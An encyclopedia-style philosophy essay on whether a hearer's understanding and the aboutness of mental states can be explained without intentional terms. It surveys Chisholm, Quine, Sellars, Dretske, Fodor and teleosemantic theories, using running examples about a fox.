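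Convention does less to settle which animal is meant in the case of the two foxes, because "the fox" applies equally well to either. Husserl called expressions "occasional" if what they mean depends on who is speaking and in what circumstances. His examples include "I", "here" and "the lamp", when someone asks for it in the evening and means his own. The brother can see the thin fox, so for him the circumstances single it out, while Nora's past experience singles out the vixen. Neither has broken a rule of English. Roger Bacon said that speakers give names new applications "all day long" without noticing, and the brother and Nora have each done so by attaching "the fox" to a different animal.

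So the answer to what "the object" of the brother's remark is depends on why someone is asking. To find out whether Nora has understood him, we compare her thought with his, so the relevant object is the thin fox. To find out whether he said what he meant to say, we look at what his words conventionally mean, which can differ from what he had in mind, as the slip of the tongue shows. The vixen matters only if we want to know what Nora is now thinking of, for example because she has gone to fetch some scraps for the animal.

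A hearer can think of the right thing and still not understand a remark, as the American philosopher Brian Loar showed in a 1976 paper. In his example, two men have been talking about someone they see on the train every morning. They don't realise that the man being interviewed on television is the same person. One of them says, "He is a stockbroker," meaning the man on the screen, and his friend takes him to mean the man on the train. The friend is thinking of the right person, but only by coincidence, and Loar concluded that he hasn't understood the remark.

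This suggests that Nora has to grasp something about how her brother is thinking of the fox, as well as which fox it is. Requiring her thought to have exactly the same content as his would be too strict. He can see the torn ear and she can't, and if Brentano was right about vague words, two people rarely have exactly the same content in mind. She needs to identify the fox in a way that her brother was relying on when he spoke. If he had said, "The fox with the torn ear is back," she could have done that even if she had never seen the fox.

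## Can a hearer's understanding be described without intentional terms?

Augustine, Marty, Husserl and Grice disagreed about what happens in a hearer, but they all described her as thinking of something, believing it or recognising what a speaker wants. By the middle of the twentieth century, many psychologists hoped to avoid such words. Behaviourists wanted to describe people and animals only by the stimuli that reach them and the responses they make. Signs looked like a promising case for this approach. A dog that has often heard a bell before its meals will salivate at the sound, and it seems possible to describe this without mentioning the dog's thoughts.

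Chisholm (1952), in *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs*, asked whether a theory without intentional terms could describe a person interpreting a remark. If it could, interpreting signs would be a counterexample to Brentano's thesis that directedness distinguishes the mental from the physical.

### Diogenes and his tub

According to legend, the Greek philosopher Diogenes lived in a tub and looked for an honest man. Chisholm pointed out that Diogenes could look for an honest man even if there weren't any, but he could sit in his tub only if it existed. Similarly, a horse can expect oats that never arrive, but it can eat only oats that are there.

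Brentano's thesis was about phenomena, and Chisholm tried to make it more exact by looking at the words we use to describe them. He called a simple statement intentional if it uses a noun phrase without implying either that there is or that there isn't anything the phrase applies to. "Diogenes is looking for an honest man" is intentional by this test, but "Diogenes is sitting in his tub" isn't. Most philosophers would now spell the term "intensional", but Chisholm spelled it with a t because he was using such statements to restate Brentano's thesis.

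Some statements that have nothing to do with minds also pass the test. "The roof is vulnerable to future hurricanes" doesn't imply that there will be any hurricanes. But we can easily reword it as "If there were a hurricane, it would damage the roof", which only says what would happen under a certain condition. By contrast, Chisholm took "'The Holy Grail' refers to a certain goblet" to be short for a statement about what English speakers use the phrase to refer to, so it does describe minds. He made an exception for comparisons such as "This lizard is smaller than a dragon". He also left open whether anyone could adequately reword statements about what is possible or what ought to happen.

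Brentano's thesis became a claim about vocabulary. We can replace "vulnerable to" with familiar words that aren't intentional, but we can't do the same for "believes", "expects" or "looks for" when we describe someone's state of mind.

The word "familiar" is there to rule out a trick. A psychologist could write "The dog has an F-expectancy" and never mention food. But if asked what an F-expectancy was, he would probably have to say that a dog has one if and only if it expects food. Chisholm therefore counted a term as intentional if people have to use intentional terms to explain it. He also ruled that a theory of signs may introduce a new technical term only if it also applies to situations without minds.

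### A bell that stands in for food

Augustine defined a sign as something that brings something else to mind. This definition doesn't help a behaviourist, because "brings to mind" is itself an intentional term. Chisholm added that "is ready for" and "behaves appropriately to" sound behavioural but are intentional too. "Is ready for", for example, is intentional because a person can be ready for a visitor who doesn't exist.

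One behavioural theory treats a sign as a substitute for its object. On this theory, a bell is a sign of food for a dog if the bell affects the dog in much the same way as food would. The difficulty is to say how similar the effects must be, and Chisholm considered three answers:

- **Some of the same effects.** This is too weak, because every stimulus causes some activity in the nervous system. Any two stimuli therefore have an effect in common, and everything would be a sign of everything else. A sneeze would be a sign of a fox.
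- **All of the same effects.** This is too strong, because food makes the dog eat. As the American philosopher Charles Morris had noted, the dog would have to try to eat the bell.
- **Effects that only the object can have.** If only food can have these effects, the bell can't have them, and nothing but food could be a sign of food.

A behaviourist will want a condition between "some effects" and "all effects", such as "the effects that matter". But those seem to be the ones that make the dog expect food, and "expect" is one of the intentional terms the theory was meant to replace.

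In *Perceiving* (1957), Chisholm discussed a more careful version by the psychologist Charles Osgood. Osgood required a sign to produce part of the behaviour that its object produces, and to do so because the organism has met the two together before. The second condition excludes the sneeze, but it also excludes too much. Chisholm had never seen the President of the United States, so on this definition no announcement could be a sign to him that the President was about to arrive. Nora has never seen the fox with the torn ear either, but she understands her brother. Osgood could reply that she learned the words "fox", "torn" and "ear" separately, in the presence of other objects. He would then have to explain how her responses to the separate words combine into a response to one particular animal.

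The philosopher Hans Reichenbach faced a similar choice when he tried to define taking something to be a dog. He proposed that a person takes something to be a dog if he is in a bodily state that he is always in when a dog stimulates his senses. Chisholm replied that being alive is such a state, so everyone alive would be taking something to be a dog. Reichenbach then required the person to have all the neural properties that he must have whenever a dog stimulates his senses. On that definition, nobody could look at a dog and take it for something else.

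### Jones goes to meet his aunt

Chisholm thought the other theory more promising. It treats a sign as preparing the organism for the object. The bell changes how the dog will react to food or to its absence. On this theory, which Chisholm stated using Husserl's word "fulfil", a thing is a sign of an event for an organism if and only if it produces a disposition in the organism that the event would fulfil or that the event's failure to occur would disrupt.

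To avoid intentional terms, the theory needs a causal account of fulfilment and disruption. Chisholm suggested using two reactions that Bertrand Russell had described, a "yes-feeling" and surprise. He was willing to assume that psychologists could describe both in purely causal terms.

Suppose someone tells Jones that his aunt is waiting at the railway station, and he understands. According to the theory, the words have put him in a state in which he would have a yes-feeling if she were there and be surprised if she weren't. But if Jones stays at home, he may have neither reaction, although he understood the message. Adding the condition that he goes to the station doesn't seem to raise any difficulty.

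But he may go there only for a minute to buy a newspaper, without thinking of his aunt. To exclude this case, we have to add that he looks for her, and "looks for" is the expression that made the sentence about Diogenes intentional. Even then, something may distract him before he finishes looking.

Suppose he does look, and his aunt is standing in front of him, but he mistakes her for someone else. He has no yes-feeling, though the message was true. Or suppose she isn't there, but he has a yes-feeling because he mistakes a stranger for her. We therefore have to add that he *perceives* that she is there, or that she isn't. "Perceives" can't just mean that light from his aunt reaches his eyes, because it did reach them when he failed to recognise her.

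The description also has to include where Jones believes he is. If he goes to the bus terminal believing that it is the railway station, he will be surprised not to find his aunt, although she is waiting where the message said. If he goes to the railway station believing that it is the bus terminal, he may be surprised to meet her. In 1957 Chisholm mentioned the further complication that Jones may find something at the station that he wants more than to find his aunt.

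Every claim about what would happen needs conditions like these. Salt dissolves in water, for example, but not if the water already holds as much salt as it can. A chemist can state this condition without using the word "soluble" or a similar term. In Jones's case, however, the missing conditions concern what he takes his situation to be, which is the kind of fact the theory was supposed to explain.

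Chisholm's example also involves more than understanding, because Jones believes the message. If he thought it was a joke, he would understand it just as well, but he wouldn't be surprised to find the platform empty. We could add the condition that he believes the message, but "believes" is another intentional term. The theory would then describe believing a message, and would not cover a hearer who understands it without believing it.

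### What Chisholm conceded

Chisholm left open whether some uses of signs can be described without intentional terms. A bell may put a dog in a bodily state in which the dog will be shocked if it doesn't get food, and physiologists may one day be able to identify that state without mentioning what the dog expects. He said that whether they can is a question for psychology, and that if they can, some signs work without anything intentional. He thought the same might be true of infants.

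The dog's case is simpler because food in the dog's mouth acts on the dog whether or not the dog has recognised the food as food. An aunt on a platform can satisfy Jones's expectation only if he recognises her.

In *The Meaning of Meaning*, C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards had suggested that ordinary uses of signs might turn out to be built from simple ones like the dog's. Chisholm replied that nobody had yet shown how, and concluded that until somebody did, "the presumption lies with the thesis of Brentano." His argument supports no more than that presumption. He showed that the best definition he could construct fails and that each obvious repair uses an intentional word, but he didn't prove that no definition could succeed.

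### Repairing the test

The 1952 test for intentional statements had faults. "Diogenes is not sitting in a tub" doesn't imply that there are tubs or that there aren't any, so it seems to count as intentional, although it is only about where he is sitting. The test also misses some statements that are about minds, such as "Nora knows that the fox is in the yard", because this implies that the fox is there.

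In 1957 Chisholm replaced the test with three, and a simple sentence now had to pass only one of them:

- The sentence contains a name or description, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that anything fits the description or that nothing does.
- The sentence contains a clause such as "that there are tigers in India", and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the clause is true or that it is false.
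- Replacing a name or description with another for the same thing can turn the sentence from true to false.

The mention of denials is needed for sentences like "Diogenes is not sitting in a tub," whose denial implies that there is a tub. The replacement test applies to statements about knowledge. Chisholm observed that most people knew in 1944 that Eisenhower was in command. Eisenhower was also the man who would succeed Truman as president, but nobody knew in 1944 that the man who would succeed Truman was in command.

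This last test is too broad. It admits Searle's sentence about the number of planets and also some explanations. Suppose that all and only the animals that have hearts have kidneys. A fox's blood circulates because the fox is an animal with a heart, but not because it is an animal with a kidney. None of these statements is about anyone's mind. By contrast, "The blue line on the map stands for the river" is about what something represents, but it passes none of the tests, because it implies that there is a river and remains true under any other name for the river.

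Chisholm also weakened the thesis. He now said that we never need intentional sentences to describe what is merely physical, apart perhaps from comparisons. "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12" only means that if you press certain keys, you get a slip marked "12". But to describe believing, perceiving or wanting, we need either intentional sentences or special terms that we don't need for anything else. An example of such a term is "deer-inclusive" in "His perceptual environment is deer-inclusive", said of a man who takes something to be a deer. Allowing special terms makes the thesis easier to defend but less interesting, because geologists and biologists also have terms that they don't need outside their subjects.

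These faults are serious for anyone who wants to define the mental by the logic of sentences. They weaken the argument about Jones much less, because it requires only that we can't replace "looks for", "perceives" and "believes" when we say how he would react, whatever test we use to classify those words.

### Does thought or language come first?

If stimuli and responses aren't enough to describe understanding, a behaviourist could appeal to the use of language. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer suggested that someone thinking of a unicorn is, among other things, disposed to use symbols that designate unicorns. Chisholm answered that "designates" is also intentional, since a word can designate unicorns although there aren't any. Ayer's suggestion would therefore help only if we could define "designates" by what speakers do.

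The German-American philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a definition of roughly this kind. Suppose Karl speaks German and we want to know what his word *Hund* applies to. On Carnap's definition, it applies to whatever meets the general condition under which Karl is willing to call a thing a *Hund*. But Karl may mistake a fox for a dog. If we then ask him "*Hund?*", he will say yes, so on this definition his word for dogs applies to the fox.

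We can't define what a word applies to by what Karl calls a thing more often than not. Suppose he has met only one fox, mistook it for a dog and called it *Hund*. It would follow that his word for foxes, *Fuchs*, doesn't apply to it. The natural solution is to say that *Hund* applies to the kind of thing Karl has to *believe* he is looking at before he will use the word. That gives the right result, but anyone who accepts it can't then use language to define belief. Chisholm reported that Carnap later conceded that "designates" should be defined in terms of "believes".

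The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars drew a different lesson and argued about it with Chisholm in letters published in 1958. Chisholm held that language gets its directedness from thought. Rosenthal quotes him as writing that thoughts "would be intentional even if there were no linguistic entities". Chisholm added that if thoughts weren't intentional, nothing would be. Chisholm (1984) still defended this order of explanation, and named it, in *The Primacy of the Intentional*.

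Sellars thought we should explain the directedness of thoughts by comparing them with meaningful speech. In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), he imagined people who can talk about public objects and about what one another's words mean, but who have no concept of an inner thought. One of them notices that people often behave intelligently without saying anything, and explains this by supposing that something like speech goes on inside them. Sellars took this to show how we could acquire the concept of a thought, and why we describe thoughts, like sentences, as being about things.

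Sellars claimed that we understand what it is for a thought to be about a fox only because we understand what it is for a sentence to be about one. He agreed that when Nora's brother says there is a fox in the yard, a thought leads him to say it. Rosenthal sides with Chisholm because thinking comes before the speech that expresses it and often occurs without any speech. Sellars could accept both points, since his claim was about which concept depends on the other.

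Sellars's account of meaning makes the dispute harder to settle. He understood "*Hund* means dog" as the claim that *Hund* has the role in German that "dog" has in English. If a word's role depended only on which objects are present when speakers use it, Karl and the fox would be a problem for Sellars too. But he thought rules determine the role, and rules allow for mistakes. Karl misapplies *Hund* because German speakers shouldn't call a fox that, whatever they believe about it. Chisholm could fairly reply that people have to understand a rule before they can follow it, and that understanding is intentional. Sellars therefore needs to explain how children learn to speak correctly before they can understand any rule about speaking.

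Tsuchiya notes in *Meaning and Intentionality* that both men denied that we can translate talk of thinking and believing into pure descriptions of behaviour, so the letters weren't a quarrel about behaviourism.

### Two ways to take the failure

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) also accepted Chisholm's negative result, but not the conclusion Chisholm wanted to draw from it. According to Quine, the result can be taken to show "the indispensability of intentional idioms" and the need for an independent science of intention, or it can be taken to show that these idioms have no basis and that such a science would be empty. Unlike Brentano, Quine took the second view.

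His reasons come from an imagined case of translation. A linguist is studying a language that no outsider has learned. When a rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai". On Chisholm's view, the linguist can't match this word with "rabbit" just by noting when rabbits are there, because the speaker will assent to it whenever he believes there is a rabbit, even if he is wrong. Quine answered that the linguist should match the two words by the stimulation that prompts people to assent to them, rather than by the presence of rabbits. A stuffed rabbit that fools the speaker will probably fool the linguist too. Quine's answer would also help with Karl, since a fox that looks like a dog to a German may well look like one to an Englishman.

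Quine used this method to define some beliefs. Roughly, a man believes that there is a rabbit there if he has just had the kind of stimulation that would make us agree to "There's a rabbit", and he knows how to use some sentence that the same kind of stimulation would make him agree to. But this works best for things in view, and Jones is at home when he hears about his aunt, while Nora hasn't seen her fox. Quine acknowledged that the method becomes less effective as sentences depend less on the speaker's current stimulation.

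Quine also thought that matching stimulations couldn't show what a single word stands for. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are parts of it, so the same sights would prompt a speaker to say "Gavagai" whether it meant "rabbit" or "attached part of a rabbit". To choose between these translations, a linguist must make further assumptions about the language's grammar, and Quine argued that different sets of assumptions could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say. Yet if we say that the speaker uses the word for things he believes to be rabbits, we talk as if only one translation were correct. Quine thought there was no single correct translation, and that this was why nobody could translate intentional terms into non-intentional ones.

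Quine compared reporting what someone thinks to acting a part. If Nora's brother tells a neighbour, "Nora thinks the fox has gone," he imagines himself in her place and says what he would then say. People do this even for animals such as mice. Quine thought that such reports could be more or less faithful but that there was no fixed standard for judging them. He wanted to keep them in everyday life and exclude them only from the strictest scientific description, which would mention just the physical constitution and behaviour of organisms.

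Quine's case depends on assuming that if physical facts and speech behaviour don't settle what a word means, nothing does. A follower of Brentano would reject that assumption, because he believes Nora knows by inner perception that she is thinking of a fox and not of attached fox parts. Quine also has to explain why reports of belief are so useful. If the neighbour hears that Nora thinks the fox has gone, he can predict that she will let the hens out. The success of such predictions suggests that the reports describe something real in her, even if imprecisely.

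### Translating and explaining

Chisholm and Quine both drew large conclusions from the failure to translate intentional terms into non-intentional ones. According to *Chisholm on Intentionality* (1982), a doctoral dissertation, Chisholm maintained throughout his writings that intentionality provides a basis for distinguishing the mental from the physical in what there is, as well as in how we talk. But a word can resist translation without marking a difference in what there is. People knew what they meant by "water" long before anyone had heard of hydrogen, and although no definition in terms of hydrogen and oxygen would have captured that meaning, chemists still explained what water is.

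Quine made a similar point about "soluble". People called substances soluble before they knew anything about molecules, because they assumed that some hidden feature made them dissolve. Chemists later identified that feature. Scientists might identify Jones's expectation in the same way. We now describe it by what he would do if he went to the station, looked around and recognised his aunt, but it may also be a brain state that can be described in other terms. If so, the difficulty of listing everything he might do would be weak evidence that the state isn't physical.

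So Chisholm's demand for a replacement in familiar terms is too strict as a test of whether science can explain understanding, but his examples are still a good test of any proposed explanation. An explanation of Jones's expectation has to show why a particular brain state is about his aunt, not just that it occurs whenever he expects her. It has to show this even for the moment when a stranger on the platform gives him the yes-feeling. Crane (1998) reports in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* that causal theories of directedness have had great difficulty with such mistakes.

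## Can causes and functions explain how a state is about something?

Since the late 1970s, several philosophers have tried to explain states such as Jones's expectation without translating the intentional words used to describe them. They look for the physical facts that make a state about something. According to *Intentionality*, the American philosopher Fred Dretske described the task as showing how to "bake a mental cake using only physical yeast and flour".

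A successful explanation would have to give Nora's thought a definite object, so that she is thinking of a fox and not of "a fox or a cat", or of a pattern of light in her eye. It would have to allow her to be wrong, as when she takes the neighbour's cat for the fox. It would also have to cover things that are out of sight, like a fox she has only heard about, and things that don't exist, like the one her brother made up. It would have to do all this without using intentional terms. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that Grice's analysis of meaning doesn't qualify, because it relies on what speakers intend and hearers recognise, and Grice didn't explain how those mental states get their objects.

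In a 1977 paper, Dennis Stampe considered a photograph of one of two identical twins, Judy and Trudy. It looks as much like Trudy as Judy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Brentano's and Marty's appeals to likeness lacked this kind of causal link, so they couldn't exclude the fox asleep behind the shed.

### Why information can't be false

Dretske worked out a causal approach in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). He held that a signal carries the information that something is F if the probability that it is F is 1 given the signal and lower without it, whether or not anyone receives the information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives his doorbell example. If the doorbells in a neighbourhood ring only when a person is pressing them, their ringing carries the information that someone is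 at the door. If people start making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels start ringing them, the ringing no longer carries that information. On this definition, the air in front of Aquinas's wall may well carry information about the wall, as Klima claimed.

In the 1981 book, the probabilities also depended on what the receiver already knew. Since "knew" is an intentional term, Dretske later replaced the receiver's knowledge with fixed background conditions, such as the bell's wiring working properly.

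The definition doesn't allow a state to be mistaken. Suppose Nora is walking home in the dark and takes a horse for a cow. Her brain enters a state, C, that it also enters when she sees cows. We want to say that C is about cows and that Nora has made a mistake. But a horse has just produced C, so the probability that there is a cow, given C, is less than 1, and C doesn't carry the information that there is a cow. At most it carries the information that there is a cow or a horse in the dark, which is true. The same reasoning turns any mistake into a correct report of something broader. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because "a cow or a horse in the dark" is a disjunction.

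One possible answer is that the state C is about whatever produces it in good light. Fodor asked why C should keep that meaning at night, when it might just as well mean "cow" by day and "cow or horse" in the dark.

Dretske's own solution, in 1981, appealed to learning. While Nora is learning about cows, her teacher makes sure that only cows produce C. After the training, C is about cows, so if a horse produces it, Nora has made an error. Fodor objected that if Nora had met the horse in the dark on the last day of her training, it would have produced C then too. So the training seems to have connected C with cows or horses in the dark, and nobody tested it with a horse. Saying that her teacher meant her to learn about cows would bring in an intentional term, "meant". It is also hard to say when a child stops learning a concept and starts using it.

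### When the mistake depends on the truth

Fodor's own theory starts from the observation that horses in the dark produce C in Nora only because cows do. She takes the horses for cows, so if cows stopped producing C, the horses would stop too. But if she learned to recognise horses in the dark, cows would still produce C. The false cases therefore depend on the true ones, but not the other way round.

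According to Fodor, C is about cows if:

- it is a law that cows cause C;
- anything else that causes C does so only because cows do, and not the other way round;
- this dependence holds at the present time, and isn't just a matter of how the connections arose.

The last condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dog. The bell makes the dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivating isn't a thought about food. The theory also covers thoughts that aren't mistakes. If someone asks Nora which animal gives us milk, the question may produce C even though no cow is present, and it does so only because C is already connected with cows.

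The main objection is that Fodor doesn't explain why the dependence should hold. C is a chemical event in the brain. A drug or an electrode could presumably cause it even if cows never had, and in that case C fails the second condition, as almost any brain state would. For horses, the obvious explanation of the dependence is that C is about cows and Nora mistakes the horse for one. But then the dependence results from what C is about, so it can't be what makes C about cows. Fodor could reply that his conditions don't mention meaning, whatever explains why they hold. That is true, but the dependence still seems to be a reliable sign of what a state is about rather than what makes the state about it.

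### What a heart is for

Another way to allow for error is to explain aboutness by functions, as "teleosemantic" theories do. Most proponents of these theories accept a historical view, on which a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its kind did that led natural selection to preserve them. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump because that is why earlier hearts were preserved. A heart that has stopped still has this function, so a function is a standard that something can fail to meet, although nobody set it.

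From 1986 Dretske held that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. The revised version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* recounts that he tested this by looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and thought he might have found it in certain ocean bacteria. These bacteria contain tiny magnets that respond to the earth's magnetic field and steer them down into mud with little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their death. The magnets have then misrepresented the water above if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but they have made no mistake if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured the magnets for both, because the bacteria find the mud by following the field.

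Human perception raises the same problem. Nora sees the fox by the light it reflects, so a state that indicates the fox also indicates the light. Dretske suggested that a creature's state is about the more distant thing if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect it. Nora can learn to recognise a fox by its smell or its bark, so there is no fixed list of nearer signals that her state could be about instead. Barry Loewer pointed out that the list is complete once the creature dies and can learn no more. Dretske's suggestion also makes it hard to see how senses that work from birth could be about anything.

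### Beavers, bees and Nora's brother

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), the American philosopher Ruth Millikan shifted attention from what causes a sign to what happens when somebody uses it. In her standard example, a beaver senses danger and slaps its tail on the water, and the beavers that hear the slap dive for cover. She calls the first beaver the producer of the sign and the others its consumers. Natural selection has adapted the producer and the consumers to each other.

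To find out what the splash is about, Millikan first asks what purpose the consumers' response serves, which is escaping danger. She then looks at past occasions when diving when they heard a splash helped beavers survive, because those occasions explain why beavers still do it. On those occasions there really was danger nearby. Danger must therefore be present for the consumers to do their job in what Millikan calls the "Normal" way, so the splash means that there is danger here and now.

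Millikan's "Normal" conditions need not be usual. Most of a beaver's warning splashes could be false alarms, as long as enough of them came at dangerous moments for diving to be worthwhile. A splash made when there is no danger is still false, however often that happens. Under Dretske's definition of information, a single false alarm would prevent splashes from carrying the information that there is danger, because the probability of danger given a splash would be below 1.

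The signs also form a system. A splash at another time or place means danger at that time or place. Honeybees have a richer system, in which the length and direction of a bee's dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar. Replacing one name in a sentence with another changes which individual the sentence is about. So a sentence that nobody has used before can have a definite meaning, because its words have a history.

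Millikan applied the same account to speech. When Nora hears her brother say that there is a fox in the yard, he is the producer and she is the consumer. People keep using and responding to such sentences because the responses have often been useful, and they were useful in the normal way when there was a fox. So the sentence is about a fox because of what hearers have generally done with such words. The hearer doesn't have to recognise the speaker's intention, as she does in Grice's account, so a three-year-old can be a consumer. If the brother says "fox" when he means "box", the sentence is still about a fox because of the word's history.

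The sentence also means the same thing if Nora thinks he is joking and does nothing, just as a splash still means danger if one beaver ignores it. But then Millikan has explained what the sentence is about, but not what Nora's understanding of it consists in. To explain that, Millikan has to treat the state that the sentence produces in Nora as a further sign, with a producer and a consumer inside Nora. The producer would be whatever turns heard speech into that state, and the consumer would be whatever uses the state to guide her actions.

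Chisholm's difficulty with Jones returns here, because what Jones does about his aunt depends on his other beliefs. The British philosopher David Papineau, who also published a theory of this kind in 1984, answered it by starting with desires. In his theory, a desire's content is the result that its biological purpose is to produce. A belief's content is then roughly the condition under which acting on the belief is guaranteed to satisfy the desire. If a hungry person goes to the fridge, he believes there is food in it, but he must also have a belief about where the fridge is. Papineau therefore applied his rule to whole sets of beliefs, and proposed working out what each belief contributes by comparing different sets that include it.

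The same method could distinguish Jones's belief about his aunt from his belief that he is at the railway station, without first describing either in intentional terms. But Papineau's rule isn't yet right, because a person can fail even if all his beliefs are true. Success also depends on conditions he may have no beliefs about, such as gravity and oxygen.

### The frog and the pellet

Frogs shoot out their tongues at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. They also snap at pellets that an experimenter flicks past them. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the frog's brain state is then false.

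Fodor thought that a state's function couldn't determine what the state is about. Suppose that in a frog's pond all the small, dark, moving things are flies, and all the flies are small, dark and moving. Snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would then have been equally good for frogs, so we could describe the function of the state that makes a frog snap either way. The usual reply is that selection preserves a part because of what it causes, as it preserved hearts because they pump and not because they thump. This doesn't settle the frog's case, since frogs survived both because they responded to small, dark, moving things and because the response got them fed.

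Millikan focuses on the consumer of the state, the system that directs the tongue. Its function is to feed the frog, and in the past it did so only when food was within reach. So on her theory, the state means that frog food is there, and it is false when the object is a pellet.

Karen Neander, an Australian philosopher, bases a state's content on the system that produces it. A visual system can be selected only for responses it can make, and the frog's eyes respond to something's being small, dark and moving, not to how nutritious it is. So the state means that something small, dark and moving is there. This is true of the pellet, and the frog has merely been unlucky. Neander thinks this is also the content scientists need to explain how frogs see. Her theory still allows mistakes, as when a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, snaps at an experimenter's hand or its own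 legs.

Neander adds a clause to explain why the state isn't about the light between the fly and the eye. On her account, the state is about the thing that reflects the light, because the visual system was selected to respond to the light as a means of responding to that thing, and not the reverse.

Paul Pietroski tested Millikan's theory with an imaginary species, the kimu, that had been colour-blind until a mutation made some of them enjoy seeing red. They now climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators called snorf that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spread only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state that red produces in a kimu means that no snorf are nearby, although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would run towards a red flag surrounded by them. Millikan accepts this result. She replies that a state needn't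 be about what causes it. Otherwise, no animal could recognise something as food, because nothing looks nutritious.

A related worry is that Millikan's theory will assign contents that are too detailed. The frog benefited only if the fly wasn't infected and no crow was nearby, so the frog's state might have to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan answers that the frog's eyes receive no information about infections or crows, so they can't have the function of producing states that match such conditions. The answer is plausible, but it relies on what the producer of the state can detect, which is Neander's starting point.

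Neander and Millikan both seem to be partly right. When Nora took the cat under the hedge for the fox, she saw the reddish shape correctly but was wrong in her thought about the animal. Neander's theory fits the seeing, which is all Neander meant it to cover, and Millikan's fits the thought. Nora can be right about one and wrong about the other because her seeing and her thought are separate states. The frog may have only one state that serves as both, and then there may be no fact about which content is correct.

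Karl Bergman defends a view of this sort, arguing that some states have indeterminate contents, that this is no more disastrous than vagueness, and that it needn't extend to human beliefs. He also reports that the debate has produced no consensus. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the indeterminacy objection is a leading reason people came to think the whole project might fail.

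Philosophers are also still discussing Neander's treatment of the light. Peter Schulte has tried to improve on it by appealing to perceptual constancies. A fox seems to Nora to stay the same colour when it walks from sun into shade, although the light reaching her eye changes. This suggests that her experience is about the fox rather than the light. In a forthcoming paper listed on PhilArchive, Lance Balthazar challenges this proposal with evidence from colour constancy and the chemistry of colours.

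In 2010, Tyler Burge published an objection that applies to every theory in this group. He considers it a deep mistake to equate truth with fulfilling a biological function, because fulfilling a function is only practical success. Suppose Nora wrongly believes that a fox is nearby and shuts in the hens, just before a badger arrives. Her belief was false, but it saved them. Millikan can answer that the belief didn't succeed in the normal way, because lucky accidents like this are not why people form beliefs about foxes. This answer deals with the example, but it also shows that she can't define truth as usefulness alone and must include the history behind such beliefs.

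### Functions from learning

Natural selection can't have provided a function for every state of Nora's brain. It is too slow to have prepared her for refrigerators, and probably too coarse to have shaped individual groups of neurons. In his 2018 book, the British philosopher Nicholas Shea therefore allows functions to come from several sources. A result can count as a system's function if natural selection or learning has stabilised it, or if producing it has helped that individual survive. He also accepts functions given by a designer.

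Shea requires the system to produce the result robustly, which means in response to different inputs and in a range of circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers when either the temperature or the light changes barely meets this condition, and one that responds only to temperature doesn't meet it. Some critics think this condition admits far too many systems.

The system must also achieve its result through inner states that are usefully related to the world, and Shea allows more than one such relation. An inner state may carry information, in the weaker sense that it makes some condition more probable. Or the structure of a set of states may correspond to the structure of something outside, as the distances between dots on a map correspond to the distances between towns. If Nora has learned her way around the village, relations among some of her brain states may mirror the layout of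 the lanes, and she may use those relations to find a way home that she has never taken. This doesn't require any single lane to cause a single state.

Shea also drops the requirement that every sign pass from a producer to a separate consumer. This is an advantage when applying the theory to brains, whose parts are too closely connected to divide into producers and consumers. Millikan's division remains the natural one for speech between two people.

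### Foxes that aren't there

Chisholm argued that aboutness can't be a physical relation because people can think about things that don't exist. The usual reply is that complex thoughts are made out of simpler ones. When Nora's brother is joking, the fox with a torn ear doesn't exist, but she can still think of it by combining her states for foxes, ears and being torn, each of which has a history that involves real examples. Likewise, people can think of unicorns by combining thoughts of horses and horns.

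This fits Brentano's 1911 view, since the whole thought needn't be a relation to anything even if its simplest parts depend on relations to real things. It would also begin to explain what makes Nora a fox-thinker rather than a hen-thinker, which Kriegel's reading of Brentano left open.

Fodor could also appeal to laws, because a law could connect unicorns with a state of the brain even if there are no unicorns. But laws connect kinds of things, so this doesn't help with a single object such as Vulcan, a nonexistent planet that nineteenth-century astronomers looked for inside the orbit of Mercury.

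Building thoughts out of simple parts works only if each of the simplest parts refers to something, and some philosophers doubt that they all do. It is also unclear how to build most of the concepts people have. A thought about tomorrow is not caused by tomorrow, and nobody has shown in detail how a history of useful responses could lead to the concept of democracy. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article calls this the most serious objection to teleosemantic theories, but adds that no other natural explanation does better.

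### A hearer made by lightning

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that a random collision of particles in a swamp produced an exact physical copy of him, which he called Swampman. Swampman would go home and talk to Davidson's friends, who wouldn't notice anything odd. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on the historical view none of his parts has a function, and his brain states aren't about anything. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports that this case was the most important reason the author's colleagues who favour natural explanations of the mind gave for not accepting teleosemantics.

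Suppose lightning makes a copy of Nora, and her brother tells the copy that there is a fox in the yard. His sentence is about a fox because its words have their usual history. The copy goes out and shuts in the hens. But according to Millikan, she hasn't understood him, because none of her states is about a fox.

One response is that the appearance of design misleads us. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard assembling a copy of his old car, except that the needle of the "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nobody made the gauge to do anything, so it isn't failing to do anything, even though we are tempted to call it broken. Dretske thought we should correct our intuition about Swampman in the same way.

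Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about Swampman are irrelevant. A liquid that looks and tastes like water isn't water if its chemical make-up is different, whatever people would have said before they knew any chemistry. Similarly, Swampman may seem to have beliefs without having any, if having a history is part of what a belief is.

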